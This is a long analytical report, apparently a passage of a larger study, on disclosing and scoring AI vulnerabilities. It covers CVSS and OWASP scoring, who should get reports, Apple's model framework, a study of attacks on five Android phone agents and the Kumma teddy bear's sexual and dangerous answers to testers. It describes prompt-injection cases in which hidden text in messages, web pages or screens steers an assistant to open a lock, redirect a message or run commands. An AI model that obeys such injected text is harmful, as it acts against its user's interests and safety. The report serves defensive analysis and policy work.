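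OpenAI's announcement does not specify how many trials a researcher must run, and a short test will often misclassify attacks near the threshold. In a ten-trial test, an attack with a true success rate of exactly 50% falls below the threshold 38% of the time, while one with a true rate of 40% passes 37% of the time. With 100 trials, the 40% attack would pass only about 3% of the time. The announcement also does not specify which conditions the researcher may hold constant. An attack could work 80% of the time when the user asks for a summary of today's messages, but 10% of the time across everything people ask.

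A better rule would require reporters to state how many trials they ran and under what conditions, and would accept a lower reproduction rate when the harm is serious and the attacker can retry unnoticed. OpenAI could still fix a less reliable flaw under its present rule, because the threshold only determines which flaws the bounty covers.

### CVSS and a flaw that works sometimes

Companies usually rate severity with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), maintained by FIRST, a US non-profit organisation for security response teams. Scores range from 0 to 10, with 4.0 to 6.9 rated medium, 7.0 to 8.9 high, and 9.0 or more critical. The published number is typically the base score, which combines how easily an attacker can exploit the flaw with how much damage follows, assuming a reasonable worst case.

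Suppose an attacker sends a phone's owner a message with hidden instructions to operate a smart lock. When the owner asks the phone's assistant to read new messages, the assistant follows those instructions. The score below is illustrative, calculated with FIRST's version 3.1 formula and not taken from any company's advisory.

| Metric | Choice | Value | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack vector | Network | 0.85 | The attacker can send the message from anywhere |
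| Attack complexity | Low | 0.77 | The analyst treats the attack as repeatable |
| Privileges required | None | 0.85 | The attacker needs no access to the phone |
| User interaction | Required | 0.62 | The owner has to ask for the messages |
| Scope | Changed | – | A flaw in the assistant affects a separate device |
| Confidentiality | Low | 0.22 | The attacker learns a little, such as whether the door is locked |
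| Integrity | High | 0.56 | Opening the lock has a serious consequence |
| Availability | None | 0 | Everything keeps working |

The first four values give the exploitability part of the score:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835

The last three combine into 1 − (0.78 × 0.44 × 1) = 0.6568. Because the scope changes, the impact part is:

7.52 × (0.6568 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.6568 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 4.717

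The sum of the two parts, multiplied by 1.08, is 8.157. CVSS rounds up to one decimal place, so the score is 8.2, which is rated high. If the analyst chooses high attack complexity instead, the complexity value drops from 0.77 to 0.44 and exploitability falls to 1.620. The total is then 6.844, which rounds up to 6.9 and is rated medium.

It is unclear whether an injection that works only some of the time has low or high attack complexity. Under CVSS version 3.1, complexity is low if an attacker "can expect repeatable success", and high if success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, so that the attacker has to invest measurable effort first. The attacker can't control the model's random choice of words, which suggests high complexity, but resending the message takes almost no effort, which suggests low.

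Experts on ordinary software disagree in a similar way. The Eclipse Foundation, which supports open-source projects, says high complexity includes attacks that need "multiple attempts", such as exploiting a race condition, where the attacker has to get the timing right. Analysts at the US National Vulnerability Database appear to read the metric more narrowly. In NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Statistics for HCL Software as of 06/05/2026* (2026), they changed one of HCL's ratings from high to low because they found no race condition, secret or interception of traffic. On that reading, a prompt injection would normally count as low complexity however often it failed.

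The metric has only two values, so neither captures the success rate. An attack that works 45% of the time and one that works 1% of the time could both score 6.9. Optional adjustments in version 3.1 help a little. One lowers the score if the demonstration doesn't work in all situations, but only from 8.2 to 7.8. Another reflects confidence that the flaw exists, but a hundred trials can establish that beyond doubt even if the attack usually fails.

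FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) handles this better. It excludes the number of attempts from attack complexity and adds a metric, attack requirements, for conditions without which an attack "may succeed only occasionally". Checkmarx, which sells software security tools, cites a 2024 flaw in OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to remote computers, where the attacker had to win a race condition, which depends on timing. A prompt injection might qualify by analogy, but FIRST's examples involve timing and network position, not randomness in a model's output. The new metric also has only two values.

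The lock attack works only if the owner has let the assistant control the lock. In its *user guide* for version 3.1, FIRST tells analysts to assume the configuration an attack needs, if that configuration is reasonable. Connecting an assistant to a lock is presumably reasonable if the manufacturer advertises it, so the base score would stay the same even though most owners haven't done so.

Jailbreaks fit CVSS worse than this injection does. The version 3.1 formula returns zero if a flaw has no effect on confidentiality, integrity or availability, and a toy saying something vile to a child arguably has no such effect. Version 3.1 also leaves threats to life out of the score, though version 4.0 counts human safety among the things a flaw can affect. *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security*, from the bug bounty company Intigriti, concludes that CVSS is still right for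 many AI security findings but that safety findings need a different approach.

Researchers who scored jailbreaks with CVSS learned little from the results. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (2024) rated 56 attacks on language models under four systems, including CVSS, and found minimal variation in the scores. These scores are weak evidence, however, because they average the judgements of three language models, and of eight jailbreak scores the paper prints, three do not follow from the metrics listed beside them. Two scores of 7.2 should be 5.8, and a 5.4 should be 3.7.

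*LLM in the Middle* (2025), a review of threats to systems built on language models, also found that most jailbreaks received the same severity rating. It compared CVSS with a general risk-rating method from OWASP, a software security non-profit. OWASP's method usually gave the higher rating and labelled six threats critical, while CVSS labelled none critical. Identical ratings are a fault only if the jailbreaks differ in severity, as they surely do when one yields rude language and another yields help with a weapon. CVSS does not capture this difference because it has no metric for what the text says.

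### Microsoft's severity classification

Microsoft (2023) added AI flaws to its severity scale, the bug bar, to give researchers and its own engineers a common basis for discussing reports. In the current version, the rating of a prompt injection depends on what the attacker achieves and whether the victim has to do anything. An injection that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions on their behalf is rated critical if it needs no interaction, and important, one level lower, if the victim has to click something.

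CVSS draws the same distinction. If the assistant in the lock example read messages without being asked, the user interaction metric would change to "none" and the score would rise.

| Version of the lock attack | CVSS 3.1, low complexity | CVSS 3.1, high complexity | Microsoft's scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owner asks for the messages | 8.2 (high) | 6.9 (medium) | Important |
| Assistant reads them unprompted | 9.3 (critical) | 7.5 (high) | Critical |

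Microsoft's scale describes interaction as "one or more clicks", which leaves unclear whether an ordinary spoken request counts. The table assumes that it does. The resulting lower rating may understate the danger, because asking a device for messages is normal and an attacker can count on most people doing it eventually.

Microsoft's classification has no threshold for how often an injection must work. Microsoft says only that it also considers ease of exploitation. It is stricter about attacks that infer something about a model's training data, architecture or inputs, which count only if the attacker can reach a sufficient level of confidence or accuracy. This difference makes sense, because an attacker can still use an injection that fails half the time, but a guess about whether someone's medical record was in the training data is worthless if it is wrong that often.

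Microsoft does not rate the severity of harmful content, which includes self-harm, hate speech and help with chemical or biological weapons. Instead, it decides whether each report is in scope based on factors such as how detailed the answer was and whether the information was already available. This avoids rating an offensive joke on a scale built for data theft, but it does not tell researchers which content reports Microsoft will treat as urgent. Microsoft does not count extracting a system prompt as a vulnerability.

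Microsoft (2026) said in May that it was not changing its bug bar or its criteria for when a flaw requires a fix, even as AI helps people find more flaws. The company also uses CVSS for its assistants. In January it disclosed a flaw that could let an attacker extract information from M365 Copilot, its assistant for office software. CIRCL's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026) lists the flaw's score as 9.3. The record attributes the flaw to improper input checking and does not describe it as a prompt injection.

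### Scores designed for AI

Several researchers have proposed replacing or extending CVSS. *CORTEX* (2025) objects that CVSS lacks adjustments for AI-specific risks and cites work suggesting that flaws in AI systems change as the systems drift over time. This objection is reasonable for base scores, which are meant to stay constant. A silent update could raise an attack's success rate from 5% to 60% without anyone revising the score. *CIA+TA Risk Assessment for AI Reasoning Vulnerabilities* (2025) calculates risk separately before and after mitigations, based on 12,180 controlled experiments. Such measurements would also go out of date unless someone repeated them for each new model.

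*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (2026) keeps CVSS 3.1 but applies it to a sequence of steps leading to an attacker's goal, using a healthcare system as its example. If a step depends on fragile circumstances, such as rare timing, the method changes that step's attack complexity. It counts damage only when the attacker reaches the goal. That suits a phone assistant, where an injected message does no harm until a tool acts on it. But fragility still affects the score only through the attack complexity metric, which has just two values.

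The most developed proposal is the Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) from OWASP, which reached version 0.8 in March 2026, as Huang announced in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (2026). It starts from a CVSS 4.0 score and adds to it according to what the AI agent can do. An assessor gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 for each of ten factors, including its autonomy, its access to tools and how much its behaviour varies for the same input. The calculation has two steps:

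Uplift = (10 − CVSS score) × (factor total ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

AIVSS = (CVSS score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 0.97 by default and drops to 0.5 if nobody has demonstrated the attack. The mitigation factor is 1 when defences are weak or absent and 0.67 when they are strong.

Unreliability therefore raises the score. For example, a flaw might have a CVSS score of 7.0 in an agent whose other nine factors total 4. With default values for the rest, the result is 8.2 if the agent always behaves the same way and 8.5 if it is highly unpredictable. OWASP assumes that unpredictability makes a flaw worse, which is plausible because unpredictable agents are harder to test and control. But the factor describes the agent rather than the attack, so a triage team that finds an injection works 5% of the time has nowhere to enter that figure.

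The arithmetic has other problems. OWASP calls the CVSS score a floor, yet strong mitigations can take the result well below it. In OWASP's own example of an agent misusing its tools, a CVSS score of 9.4 becomes 9.9, but with strong mitigations it would be 6.6. No flaw with strong mitigations can score above 6.7, so all such flaws are rated medium or low, however much damage they do when the mitigations fail. OWASP describes the 0.67 multiplier that sets this limit as provisional. It also warns users not to average AIVSS scores, because the gap between 5 and 6 may not mean the same as the gap between 9 and 10. This advice is sound, but it is hard to reconcile with the formula, which adds and multiplies such scores itself.

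OWASP's advice on using the score is more convincing than the score itself. If most of a high score comes from the uplift, OWASP recommends restricting the agent, for example by removing tools or requiring more human oversight, instead of concentrating on the underlying flaw. For the lock attack, that could mean requiring confirmation on the phone's screen before the door opens, which would help whether the injection works 5% or 76% of the time.

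## Dividing responsibility between device maker, app developer and model provider

Whoever built an assistant can make it ask for confirmation before opening a door, since this takes only ordinary code and doesn't involve the company that trained the model. Many other fixes are beyond that developer's control, such as retraining Gemini. Google, in turn, can't remove the send button from another company's app. A vulnerability report therefore has to reach a company that controls a part where a fix is possible, and there may be several such companies.

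### What each layer can fix

| Layer | Who can change it | Flaws it can remedy | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights (the numbers a model learned in training) | Model provider; for an openly released model, anyone able to retrain it | A general tendency to obey outside content or write forbidden text | The model may refuse harmless requests or get worse at unrelated tasks |
| Provider's filters | Model provider | Forbidden text, and attacks that resemble known ones | Some legitimate answers disappear, such as a nurse's question about overdoses |
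| System prompt | Whoever built the assistant | Straying off topic; confusion about which text to trust | Usually small, but attackers can often get around it |
| Tool permissions | Whoever built the assistant, within the operating system's limits | Unauthorised actions and many leaks | More taps for the user, or fewer features |
| Display of output | App developer, or device maker for its own assistant | Leaks through links and images; text that imitates a system message | Users lose clickable links and previews |
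| Device software | Device maker | Actions on a locked phone; other apps that alter what the assistant sees | Honest apps may rely on the same functions |

Display is on the list because an answer can leak data even if the assistant has no tools. If an app automatically loads any image that an answer links to, the image request can carry private text to whoever runs the server.

In a June 2026 session for developers, Apple distinguished deterministic defences from probabilistic ones, according to a summary by NowSecure, which sells security testing for mobile apps. Deterministic defences, such as confirmation prompts, authentication and removing personal data before the model sees it, use ordinary code that enforces them every time. Probabilistic defences, such as marking outside text as untrusted or warning the model about it in the prompt, depend on how the model responds. Apple told developers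 that only deterministic defences give auditable guarantees. By that measure, the best remedies for a prompt injection usually belong to the app developer and the device maker, even though the weakness is in the model.

Suppose a travel app uses a provider's cloud model. A researcher reports that when a user asks the app to message a hotel, hidden text on the hotel's web page changes the recipient to a stranger. The app developer should get the report first, because it can make the app show the real recipient and ask the user to confirm before sending. This check works however the attacker words the hidden text. The provider should get a copy, since the same text may work in other apps, but the developer has no reason to wait for a better model. The device maker needs to act only if its software contributed, for instance by letting the app send messages from a locked phone.

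The right recipient for a jailbreak report depends on whose rule the answer broke. Suppose a homework app for twelve-year-olds runs on the same model, and a pupil gets it to explain drinking games. Restricting tool permissions would not help, because the problem is the text itself. The developer can add a stricter filter, though the app may then refuse to help with an essay on Prohibition. The provider could reasonably decline to change anything, because adults also use the model and are allowed to ask about drinking games. If the pupil had instead obtained instructions for a weapon, which the provider forbids for everyone, the report would belong mainly with the provider.

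### Forwarding a report upstream

The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), in its draft guidelines on disclosure, calls the supplier of a component the upstream vendor and the company that builds it into a product the downstream vendor. By long-standing custom, the downstream vendor takes the vulnerability report because its name is on the product. It then forwards the details upstream, gets a corrected component and ships it in an update.

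It doesn't matter much to users who wrote the faulty part. In 2025, Meta's security team told Samsung that attackers were exploiting flaws in a media library on its phones, and two Google teams reported more flaws in the same library. Samsung took the reports and fixed the phones, but didn't say in its account who wrote the library.

The custom often fails even for ordinary software. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes developers who use other people's libraries without recognising that they will need to fix the libraries' flaws. Models make this worse because a company may include one as an opaque object that its own engineers can't examine, and its product may depend on one particular version. CERT/CC adds that in conversations with AI developers, it isn't always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean.

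Secrecy about suppliers is one obstacle. A researcher can often identify a phone's image library by inspecting the software, but a cloud model is not stored on the device, and the app may present it under the developer's own brand. Piao and colleagues point out that researchers may then not know where to send a report. In their survey, 48% of model providers addressed AI flaws, compared with 17% of other companies, so users often can't see which company is best prepared to handle a report.

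Even a developer who knows the supplier may struggle to describe what failed. Two phone makers can confirm that they both use version 4.2 of a library, and they can use a CVE number to identify a flaw in it. Developers have no equally reliable way to confirm that two apps use the same model, filters and settings, so the provider may mistake a known flaw for a new one.

The hardest obstacle arises when a provider does not consider the reported flaw a defect. Seven companies in the survey excluded some AI reports because they regarded the reported attack as expected model behaviour. Piao and colleagues also describe how researchers told several providers that an invisible change to a text's encoding could mislead their commercial language models. The researchers got little response, and most providers did not fix the problem at the time.

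A provider can be right about this, as with the drinking games, but the app developer may be right too, and then each can send the researcher to the other. An image library that lets an attacker take over a phone is defective in any product, whereas whether a model's answer is a defect can depend on who is reading it, which the provider may not know.

### Samsung and flaws in chipset code

Samsung's Important Scenario Vulnerability Program, which started in August 2024, pays researchers for complete attacks on Galaxy devices. Researchers complained that they couldn't tell beforehand whether an attack would qualify. Some put a lot of work into one, but Samsung ruled the report ineligible because the flaw was in a chipset vendor's code. In March 2026, Samsung acknowledged that many researchers thought this might be unfair and changed the rule.

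The change covers only attacks that run the attacker's own code in the phone's main operating system. Samsung now pays the full reward if the attack relies on flaws in Samsung Mobile's code, and part of it if the attack combines those with flaws in another vendor's code. An attack that relies entirely on flaws in another vendor's code still earns nothing, though Samsung may pay part of the reward if that vendor is its chip division. In the same update, Samsung cut the maximum reward for these attacks from $300,000 to $200,000 for remote attacks and from $150,000 to $100,000 for local ones. Its ordinary rewards programme still excludes flaws in other companies' code.

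The rules don't mention AI models, but applying the same logic to them would give odd results. Someone who got Gemini to leak a Galaxy owner's messages through prompt injection alone would earn nothing from Samsung, but might earn part of a reward if they also exploited an overly broad permission that Samsung had granted. This is defensible because Samsung would be paying for flaws it can fix. But researchers often can't know which case applies until Samsung's engineers have examined the flaw, which was the original complaint.

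Samsung may also reject an attack that uses a flaw already known to it or to the other vendor, so a researcher can lose a reward because the bug was on a supplier's private list. The rules cover only payment. They don't commit Samsung to passing the report to the chipset vendor, which matters more to users than who gets paid. By March 2026, the programme had accepted its first eligible submission, but in a different category, so the partial rewards were still untested.

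Microsoft has widened its bug bounty to cover all its products and third-party code, according to ITPro's *OpenAI is cracking down on AI misuse*.

### Proposals for routing reports

Piao and colleagues say app companies can either run a disclosure programme and forward relevant reports to the model provider, or name the AI services they depend on and direct researchers to those providers' policies.

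For most prompt injections, forwarding the report is better than naming the supplier. The app developer knows the system prompt and the tools, and can often contain the damage before the provider has read the report. If a researcher goes straight to the provider, the provider may correctly reply that the fault lies in how the app uses the model. Naming the supplier takes less effort and would suit a tiny company with no security staff, but it leaves the researcher to work out who is responsible. Ideally a company would do both, since forwarding fails if the person who receives the report doesn't understand it.

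Longpre and colleagues built FLARE-AI, a reporting system meant to spare everyone the work of forwarding reports. The reporter fills in one form, which begins by asking whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves sexual images of children. If it involves such images, the system stops the report there and directs the reporter to the appropriate authorities. For other reports, the system produces a file readable by both people and software. The reporter can just download the file, or choose recipients from dozens of developers, coordinators and databases. If the report tags a particular model, the system adds the relevant recipients to the list.

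The design addresses a real problem, because researchers told the team they often had to fill in several overlapping forms about one flaw. It also leaves the reporter in control and doesn't keep a central store of reports by default, which would be a tempting target for attackers. But the tag helps only if the reporter knows which model is inside the product. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that spread through supply chains, including apps that call another company's model. They also acknowledge that small developers may find it harder to connect to the system. So far the evidence that it works comes from consultations and trial sessions with researchers, and there are no figures yet on whether companies fix flaws faster.

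Coordinators such as CERT/CC can investigate who is affected, which a form can't do, but they struggle with long supply chains. CERT/CC's *Multiparty CVD* warns that a coordinator will almost certainly miss some downstream vendor or make vendors who are ready wait for slower ones. Automation helps only a little, because the organisations still have to coordinate their development, testing and release.

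A cloud model provider that charges for access has a list of its customers, whereas the author of a free software library usually has no idea who uses it. The provider could therefore warn all its customers of a flaw on the same day, or at least those whose apps give the model tools. This wouldn't reach people who use the model through a reseller, and it wouldn't work for a model that anyone can download. Still, a supply agreement could easily require such warnings, along with a security contact on each side. According to HackerOne's *Guidelines and Practices for Multi-Party Vulnerability Coordination and Disclosure*, FIRST's 2020 guidelines for cases with several parties likewise start with establishing processes and relationships, and advise using a coordinator when appropriate.

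Whoever forwards a report also needs to follow up on it. *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* (2026) cites research showing the need to measure delivery, acknowledgement, acceptance and remediation separately. An app developer who sends a report to a provider's general inbox has achieved only delivery. If the developer then closes the case, the researcher may believe that someone is working on a fix when nobody is.

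### OpenAI's policies in both directions

OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025) covers flaws that OpenAI finds in other organisations' software, whether by reviewing code or using the product. A security engineer checks each report before it goes out, and staff find out whether OpenAI uses the affected software. OpenAI normally reports privately through the other company's own channel and publishes only with its consent. It sets no fixed deadline, but may publish without consent if, for example, attackers are already using the flaw or the company doesn't respond. It may also take the matter to coordinators and government agencies.

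OpenAI's policy on disclosing vulnerabilities in third-party software would plausibly cover a case in which OpenAI noticed that an app's code let injected text delete a user's files. The policy is much less useful when the weakness is in OpenAI's model and the harm occurs in the app, because it does not assure app developers that OpenAI will warn them about flaws in its own models. OpenAI also reserves the right to depart from the policy and states that the policy confers no rights on anyone.

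OpenAI's *CVE assignment policy* promises to keep external reports confidential except towards "relevant partners". This allows OpenAI to tell an affected app developer but doesn't commit it to doing so. A researcher who wants the developer to know should probably send the report to both and tell each that the other has it.

OpenAI accepts some reports about code at the boundary between companies. Its Safety Bug Bounty covers flaws in connectors, the software that links its assistants to outside services, if someone could abuse them to cause material harm, according to SecurityWeek. The programme pays up to $7,500 for severe problems that researchers can reproduce consistently. The report must also recommend mitigations, which is sensible when the fix may lie in another company's product.

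### What Apple leaves to app developers

Apple's advice on injection leaves much of the work to developers. *Secure your app*, a session that NowSecure summarised, teaches them to identify which content an attacker could control and the worst action that could result, then choose defences such as confirmations and authentication. Apple described the underlying problem as an active area of research, so it was not offering to solve it in the model first.

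The operating system takes on part of the job. Apple's App Intents system lets Siri carry out actions inside other apps, and Apple provides templates for common actions. Blake Crosley's *Apple's First-Party Answer to Prompt Injection* explains that an action that follows a template inherits information about its risks, which the system uses to decide when to ask the user for confirmation. Developers can make the authentication rule stricter but can't relax it.

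Actions that don't follow a template are more exposed. NowSecure warns that developers must set the authentication rule for these actions themselves, and that someone holding a locked phone might otherwise trigger a sensitive one through Siri. It also warns that developers can easily misapply Apple's tool for removing personal data. The tool works on one round of the model's activity at a time, so using it only at the start leaves later tool results unredacted. NowSecure sells tests for these errors and has an interest in stressing them, but the mistake is plausible.

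If a researcher reports an injection in an app like this, Apple could reasonably answer that it provided a confirmation prompt and the developer didn't use it. That answer is stronger than it would be from a provider that supplied only a model, but it weakens if hundreds of developers make the same mistake, because a safer default in the operating system would then protect more people than hundreds of separate reports. In a transcript published by Nonstrict, Apple staff describe using the same mixture of confirmation prompts and marked untrusted text when they developed Siri's AI features.

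Guidance of this kind doesn't settle who is legally responsible for a component, which depends on contracts and on statutory duties.

### Choosing a model in iOS 27

With iOS 27, announced in June 2026, Apple opened its Foundation Models framework to other companies' models. Apps had been using the framework to call Apple's on-device model. Apple's *Bring an LLM provider to the Foundation Models framework* (2026) lists the new options: Apple's larger model on its Private Cloud Compute servers, a model the developer ships inside the app, thousands of openly available models, and cloud models from outside providers. Anthropic and Google were preparing packages for Claude and Gemini. In Apple's demonstration, a developer switches models by changing a line of code.

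An app update may therefore change who can retrain the model, even though the app looks the same to its users. Apple can retrain its own models, and Anthropic can retrain Claude. A developer who ships an open model inside the app may have to replace that model without help from whoever trained it. The update may also change the filters. Apple appears to run its own filters on every call to its on-device model, but its instructions for adding an outside model don't describe any filter that the package must contain.

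Packages also add another party. A package is code that connects a model to the framework, partly by translating the conversation into the model's input format, including labels for who wrote what. Anyone can publish one. In one of Apple's examples, the package gives tool results the same label as the model's own words, because that model has no separate label for them. A tool result may be a web page written by a stranger, and labelling it as the model's own text could plausibly make the model more likely to treat it as trustworthy, although Apple's session doesn't discuss this. If so, the package's author could reduce the flaw without any changes by the model provider, the app developer or Apple.

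In the session, Apple advises packages to begin each response by sending the app an identifier for the model and another for the request. This would make reports much easier to route, because a developer who keeps the identifiers can tell the provider exactly which exchange went wrong. But Apple also lets a package run tools on the provider's servers and return only the answer, with no trace of the tool in the app's record. If a web search on those servers brought in hidden instructions, the app developer might see a strange answer and be unable to find out where it came from.

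An app can use several models in one conversation. NowSecure points out that when one AI agent hands a conversation to another in this framework, the second receives everything the first has read, including any injected instructions. Apple's on-device model might read a poisoned web page without doing anything wrong, and Claude might then take over and send the message specified in the page's instructions. Anthropic could say that the app supplied the text as part of a trusted conversation, and Apple could say that its model never acted. Only the app developer chose to combine the models, so the developer is the natural first recipient of the report.

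Many app developers will be small. Apple made its cloud model free for developers with fewer than two million first-time downloads, according to MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Major AI and Developer Tool Updates* (2026). Free access will probably attract many developers who have never received a security report.

### Five phone agents

The practical difficulties are clearest in *(A)I Sees What You Don't* (Zhang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), a study of five open-source agents that operate an Android phone for its owner: AppAgent, AppAgentX, Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA. Each agent runs on a computer connected to the phone, takes a screenshot, sends it to a model that can interpret images, and carries out the tap or typing that the model chooses. The researchers assumed that the owner had already installed a malicious app, and tried each of seven attacks 20 times on every agent it could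 affect. They counted every agent as vulnerable to at least six of the attacks, though one of MobA's six works only when the agent enters characters outside the basic Latin set.

| Flaw | Agents affected | Who can remedy it |
|---|---|---|
| The screenshot contains text too faint for the owner to see | All five | Agent developer, partly, by raising the contrast; model provider, by training the model to detect it |
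| Text sits in corners that the curved screen hides | All five | Agent developer, by masking the corners; device maker, for a full remedy |
| A fake login window covers the real app | All five | Agent developer, partly, by checking which app is open; Google, by adding a trusted marker to Android |
| Another app alters the screenshot | All except MobA | Agent developer, by sending the image straight to the computer |
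| Another app intercepts text that the agent enters | Mobile-Agent-v3, Open-AutoGLM and MobA | Agent developer, by restricting who receives it |
| An accessibility service reads what the agent types | All five | Mainly Google, because Android shows such services text from every app |
| Text from the screen runs as a command on the computer | All except Open-AutoGLM | Agent developer, completely |

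The agent developers could fix several of these flaws with ordinary code, since some agents already avoid them. MobA isn't exposed to altered screenshots because it never saves the image on the phone, and Open-AutoGLM encodes text so that it can't run as a command.

The hidden-text test counted a trial as a success if the model read the text, whether or not the agent would have obeyed it. All six models read it in at least 18 of 20 trials, even at the faintest setting. A provider could fairly reply that such a model is supposed to read faint text. But the researchers did show that an agent can obey, by combining three of the attacks on AppAgent to make a harmless command run on the computer.

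Confirmation prompts are also less reliable here than in the travel app. Zhang and colleagues note that an agent typically asks for confirmation when the model recognises an action as sensitive, so an attacker who controls what the model sees can avoid the prompt by making the action look routine. They recommend basing the prompt on the action itself.

The researchers first tried to report the flaws to companies including Tencent and Alibaba, but it was unclear whether those companies' security response centres covered open-source agent projects. The projects' pages on GitHub, a site for sharing code, had no private channel for security reports. So the researchers used public project contacts and third-party reporting services, with a 90-day window where feasible. The paper records no reply or fix from any of the five projects, though the researchers promised to add any progress in later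 revisions.

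## Harmful answers from AI toys and the withdrawal of model access

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sells a $99 teddy bear called Kumma that talks with children. In late 2025 the bear ran by default on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that FoloToy reached over the internet. When a consumer group found that Kumma would discuss sex at length, OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models. The developer of a faulty image library can't cut off access this way, because copies are already on people's phones.

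### What the testers found

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, publishes *Trouble in Toyland*, a report on dangerous toys, every year before Christmas. For the 2025 edition, Murray, Cross and colleagues (2025) bought four toys with chatbots inside. One couldn't stay connected to the internet. The others were Kumma, Grok (a stuffed rocket from Curio, unrelated to xAI's model) and Miko 3 (a small robot). The researchers asked these three about dangerous household objects, sex, drugs and violence, first in brief exchanges and then in conversations lasting ten minutes to an hour.

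In brief exchanges, all three toys tended to dodge questions about sex and drugs, though Kumma often gave some information before changing the subject. Kumma also told the researchers where to find knives, pills, matches and plastic bags. In long conversations, it became sexually explicit. Once a researcher raised a sexual topic, the bear explained it in detail and brought up others the researcher hadn't mentioned.

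OpenAI had acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards can become less reliable as a conversation gets longer. Miko 3 mostly avoided this problem because it did not retain earlier questions. Murray and colleagues point out that this lack of memory probably makes the toy less engaging.

Only adults talked to the toys in these tests, and PIRG concedes that a child is unlikely to ask the sexual questions in the same way. The toys' answers also varied, so PIRG presented its quotations as a sample, and they don't show how often a child would hear such an answer. The use of adult testers matters less for the questions about knives and matches, since a five-year-old might well ask them.

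Owners of the Kumma bear can choose among several models on a website, and the bear was running Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral, when it gave one of the most dangerous answers, step-by-step instructions for lighting a match. Cutting off OpenAI's GPT-4o could not have prevented that answer, yet OPB's *Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn* (2025) gives advice on matches as an example of what led to OpenAI's suspension.

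### Suspension and return to sale

PIRG published its report on Thursday 13 November 2025. *OpenAI Blocks Toymaker After Its AI Teddy Bear Is Caught* (Landymore) reports that OpenAI confirmed the next day that it had suspended FoloToy for violating its policies. OPB's story of 20 November places the suspension "earlier this week", but *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids* (Harding, 2025) also dates it to the day after the report.

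FoloToy at first stopped selling only Kumma. It promised to audit its model's safety, content filters, data protection and safeguards for children, according to OODA Loop's *AI-Powered Stuffed Animal Pulled From Market After Disturbing Interactions With Children*. It then withdrew all its AI toys, as its chief executive, Larry Wang, confirmed to CNN in a story that CP24 carried as *Sales of AI-enabled teddy bear suspended* (2025).

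The toys were back on sale less than two weeks after the report. Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* dates the announcement to Monday 24 November, while MustShareNews' *S'pore firm's AI teddy back on shelves after suspension* cites a LinkedIn statement from 25 November. FoloToy described a "full week" of review and testing. Its own announcement lists stronger content moderation and new safety rules deployed through its cloud system, but gives no test results.

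It is unclear which model the bear used after that. Landymore found two versions of GPT-5.1, then OpenAI's newest model, among the options offered to Kumma's owners. Neither company answered when asked whether OpenAI had restored FoloToy's access. A few days later Malay Mail (2025) reported that FoloToy's website named Coze, a chatbot platform belonging to the Chinese company ByteDance. In December Harding described Kumma as using GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the original model. These accounts may all be accurate, since the bear offers a choice of models and FoloToy can change the default. But a parent couldn't tell which company's model their child was talking to, and anyone who found a new flaw would have had trouble knowing which provider to tell.

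### Why the report went to the press

A security researcher would have had few places to report this finding, because Google and OpenAI exclude harmful content from their bug bounties and Apple and Samsung ask researchers to show a security impact. OpenAI's safety bounty, which makes some exceptions for direct harm to users, did not open until four months after the Kumma report. Even under that program, OpenAI could have replied that the flaw was in FoloToy's product.

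PIRG aims to warn parents before they buy, which publication does directly, and it wasn't seeking a bounty. Kumma's failures involved no attacker whom early publication could help, and parents who read about them could protect their children immediately by switching the bear off. A 90-day embargo would have ended in February, too late to warn parents buying Christmas presents.

Press attention also prompted companies to act. Before publishing its report, PIRG asked OpenAI about toys that use its models, and OpenAI referred the group to its usage policies. OpenAI suspended FoloToy one day after the report came out. In Britain in November 2026, a campaign group tested a plush bunny for toddlers and got sexual responses. Amazon began removing the toy after a newspaper asked about it, according to *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny* (Mortimer, 2026).

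Publicity is a poor way to deliver technical evidence, though. PIRG left some conversations out of its published material because they were unfit to print, but an engineer would most need those in full, with the time of each exchange and the model selected. PIRG could have sent them through a private channel alongside the public warning. A private disclosure process could also have set out in advance who would retest the bear and which tests it had to pass before going back on sale.

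### Suspension and the alternatives

Suspension is the fastest remedy available to a model provider. It requires no update to the toy and no cooperation from the toymaker, and it reaches toys already sold. But it stops harmless responses, such as bedtime stories, along with harmful ones. Harding recalls that when the maker of Moxie, an $800 robot, went out of business, the robot stopped working and owners had to explain to their children that they could no longer talk to it. OpenAI didn't disclose the terms of FoloToy's suspension, and Kumma could run on other companies' models, so it is unclear whether any of the bears stopped talking.

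The other remedies have different gaps. The table assumes a toy whose model runs on a server, as Kumma's does.

| Remedy | Who can apply it | Effect on toys already sold | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspending the toymaker's access | Model provider | Toys lose that provider's model at once | The toymaker can switch to another model that nobody has tested |
| Moving to a newer model | Toymaker | Immediate | Old tests no longer apply |
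| Adding filters | Toymaker or model provider | Immediate | Filters miss some harmful answers and block some harmless ones |
| Shortening the toy's memory | Toymaker | Immediate | The toy can't follow a long story |
| Stopping sales | Toymaker or retailer | None | Children keep the toys they have |
| Recalling the toy | Toymaker | Removes it from homes | Many owners never hear of a recall or ignore it |

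FoloToy paused sales and changed its software, but it didn't announce a recall. That was defensible if the changes worked, because they would reach every bear without owners having to send theirs back to Singapore. Otherwise, families who already owned the bear were no safer than before.

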